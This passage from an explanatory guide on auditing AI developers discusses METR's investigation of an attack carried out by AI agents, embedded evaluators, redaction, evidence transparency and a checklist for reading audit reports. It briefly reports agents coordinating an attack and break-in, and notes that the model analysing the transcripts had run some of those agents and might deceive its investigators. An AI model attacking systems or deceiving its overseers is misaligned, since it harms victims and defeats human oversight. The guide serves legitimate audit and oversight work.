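That scope was narrow. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, and OpenAI set the dates. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its plans to fix the problem. They also left out similar message boards that agents had used in training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after the end date. METR listed these exclusions, so a careful reader can tell that the seven answers are not a verdict on OpenAI's security.

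The investigation was originally planned to last two days and use about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps in this evidence, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger set. The new evidence corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of the agents' project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

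The investigators then tested whether they had most of the evidence. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They estimated from this sample that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of the virology filter could similarly pick 100 random documents from the training log and look for each in the developer's register of sources. This check only works if the developer didn't produce one record by copying the other.

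The investigators couldn't experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The text was also far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although that model had run most of the remaining agents in the attack. They caught it making several errors and acknowledged that they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. The analysis used about $400,000 of free API credits, as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire level 1 audit would cost.

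OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR stated at the top of its report that the text notes every redaction important to the report's conclusions. One marked redaction concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model. That may be tolerable in an account of what the agents did, but in an audit of a training-data filter it would remove the information the audit was meant to check.

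METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. Most auditors probably feel similar pressure, and few mention it.

Such pressure doesn't always prevent criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and wrote that the report did not "adequately" support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey about the use of Anthropic's model. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed an unredacted copy of another Anthropic report and commented on the redactions in the public version. This is useful because readers of the public version alone can't judge whether the missing passages change its meaning.

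### Should evaluators work inside the company?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, and that the evaluators would let outsiders verify a slowdown. At Anthropic, according to Krywko, the evaluators would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish what they found. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the arrangement would be permanent.

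Permanent access would solve some of the problems METR faced at OpenAI. Evaluators could ask for missing records as soon as they noticed a gap, and could watch decisions being made instead of reconstructing them weeks later. In the virology example, an evaluator present when a manager waived the filter for the purchased journal articles wouldn't have to find the waiver in a log.

Chiodo calls Amodei's view of the task "extremely naive". He agrees that auditors need access to people, and says that without it a million documents are as useless as none. But he fears that evaluators who have a desk at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people they have befriended. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

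METR's admission supports their concern, since its researchers felt some of this pressure after only six days on site. METR's critical review in May suggests that the pressure does not always prevent criticism. A company could reduce the risk by rotating the evaluators and having a second team that has never worked there recheck some of their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues suggest such repeat audits, with the same access, to check auditors' work.

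The critics also object to Amodei's terms on redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves this right at the outset has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redaction to be a political and commercial matter, not a technical one.

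A complete ban on redaction would expose the filter's keyword list to attackers. Edwards's objection is harder to answer, because a developer could call its filter's miss rate proprietary and an outsider couldn't tell whether it was protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration for such disputes. They would give the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. That seems better than letting the developer alone decide what to redact.

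In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Legislation could take some of the choice away from companies. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI supports a bill in the US House of Representatives that would require leading developers to accept embedded evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

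### Verifying claims or producing evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argues in a personal capacity that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Researchers have no settled way to measure the risk, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

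Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn from one another, which is difficult now because there are legal and social barriers to sharing details with competitors in private. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a disaster but gain less from fast progress, could help set standards. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

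METR's report on the attack includes the investigators' methods, many examples and a long discussion of limitations, but they didn't publish their code or the instructions they gave to the AI that analysed the transcripts. Readers can judge for themselves what the evidence means, but they can't repeat the analysis.

Cotra's argument applies only partly to the virology filter. The claim "Filter 7 caught 95% of this test set" is precise enough for an auditor to verify now. "Our model can't help anyone with a dangerous virus" is much closer to the claims Cotra describes, and a simple pass or fail would hide a great deal of the auditor's judgement. For such a claim, the client should ask for the results and the reasoning behind them, even if the auditor gives no overall verdict.

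Some evidence about the filter, such as the test documents, cannot be as public as Cotra would like, so other auditors with suitable access would have to check it.

### Whether companies act on the findings

An audit makes a product safer only if somebody fixes what the auditor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a duty to correct failures.

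*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, tried to measure how often companies respond. It covered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the researchers classified 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

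Of the 211 findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% is the share of findings for which the researchers found no published company response explicitly linked to the finding, so it may include problems that companies fixed quietly. Developers may have good reasons not to describe how they closed a gap in a virology filter. Still, an outsider who reads about a serious failure usually has no way to find out whether the company corrected it.

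A client can ask for a contract in which the developer agrees to answer each finding in writing within 30 days and the auditor retests every fix before publishing the final report. The auditor can then state which problems remain, even if the details of the fixes have to stay secret.

### When the findings expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each conclusion to include the conditions it depends on and to expire automatically when those conditions change. They would review slow-changing areas such as a company's governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the live product continuously.

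For the virology audit, different conclusions would expire at different times.

| Conclusion about version 4.1 | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|
| The filter missed few hazardous documents | New evidence about the old data, or a change to what counts as hazardous |
| The model has little knowledge of virology | Any further training, or a better method of bringing out hidden knowledge |
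| The model refuses hazardous requests | Further training, a new system prompt or a new kind of jailbreak |
| The classifier blocks hazardous answers | A new threshold, a new exemption or a new way of disguising answers |
| The app runs the audited model | The next update |

The conclusion about the old data could stay valid for years, but the one about the app might stay valid for only a week, so a single expiry date would not suit the whole audit.

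### A checklist for reading an audit report

1. Which claim did the auditor test? An opinion that the developer "follows its safety policy" may not cover the virology filter at all.
2. Which models, products and dates did the audit cover? Look for the exclusions, and check whether the developer refused access to anything.
3. Do the time and access fit the conclusion? Three weeks with an API can't support a claim about training data.
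4. Which facts came only from the developer? METR marks many of these with phrases such as "OpenAI stated". If the conclusion depends on one of them, the auditor hasn't verified it independently.
5. How did the auditor check that the evidence was complete? A thorough search of the wrong dataset proves very little.
6. Who chose the tests and the pass marks, and when? The developer shouldn't have seen the questions, and the auditor should have set the pass marks before seeing the results.
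7. Would the tests have detected a failure? The auditor should have tried them on known failures, such as hazardous documents planted in a copy of the data.
8. How large were the samples, and how uncertain are the results? "No hazardous answers" means much more after 100,000 varied requests than after 100 similar ones.
9. Who chose and paid the auditor? Shares, free computing, previous jobs and hopes of future access all matter as well as fees.
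10. Who could redact the report? The auditor should state whether the missing material affects the conclusions, and who has seen the full version.
11. What did the developer do about the problems? A promise to fix something is weaker evidence than a successful retest.
12. What has changed since the audit? Compare the model version, safeguards and products in the report with the ones in use today.
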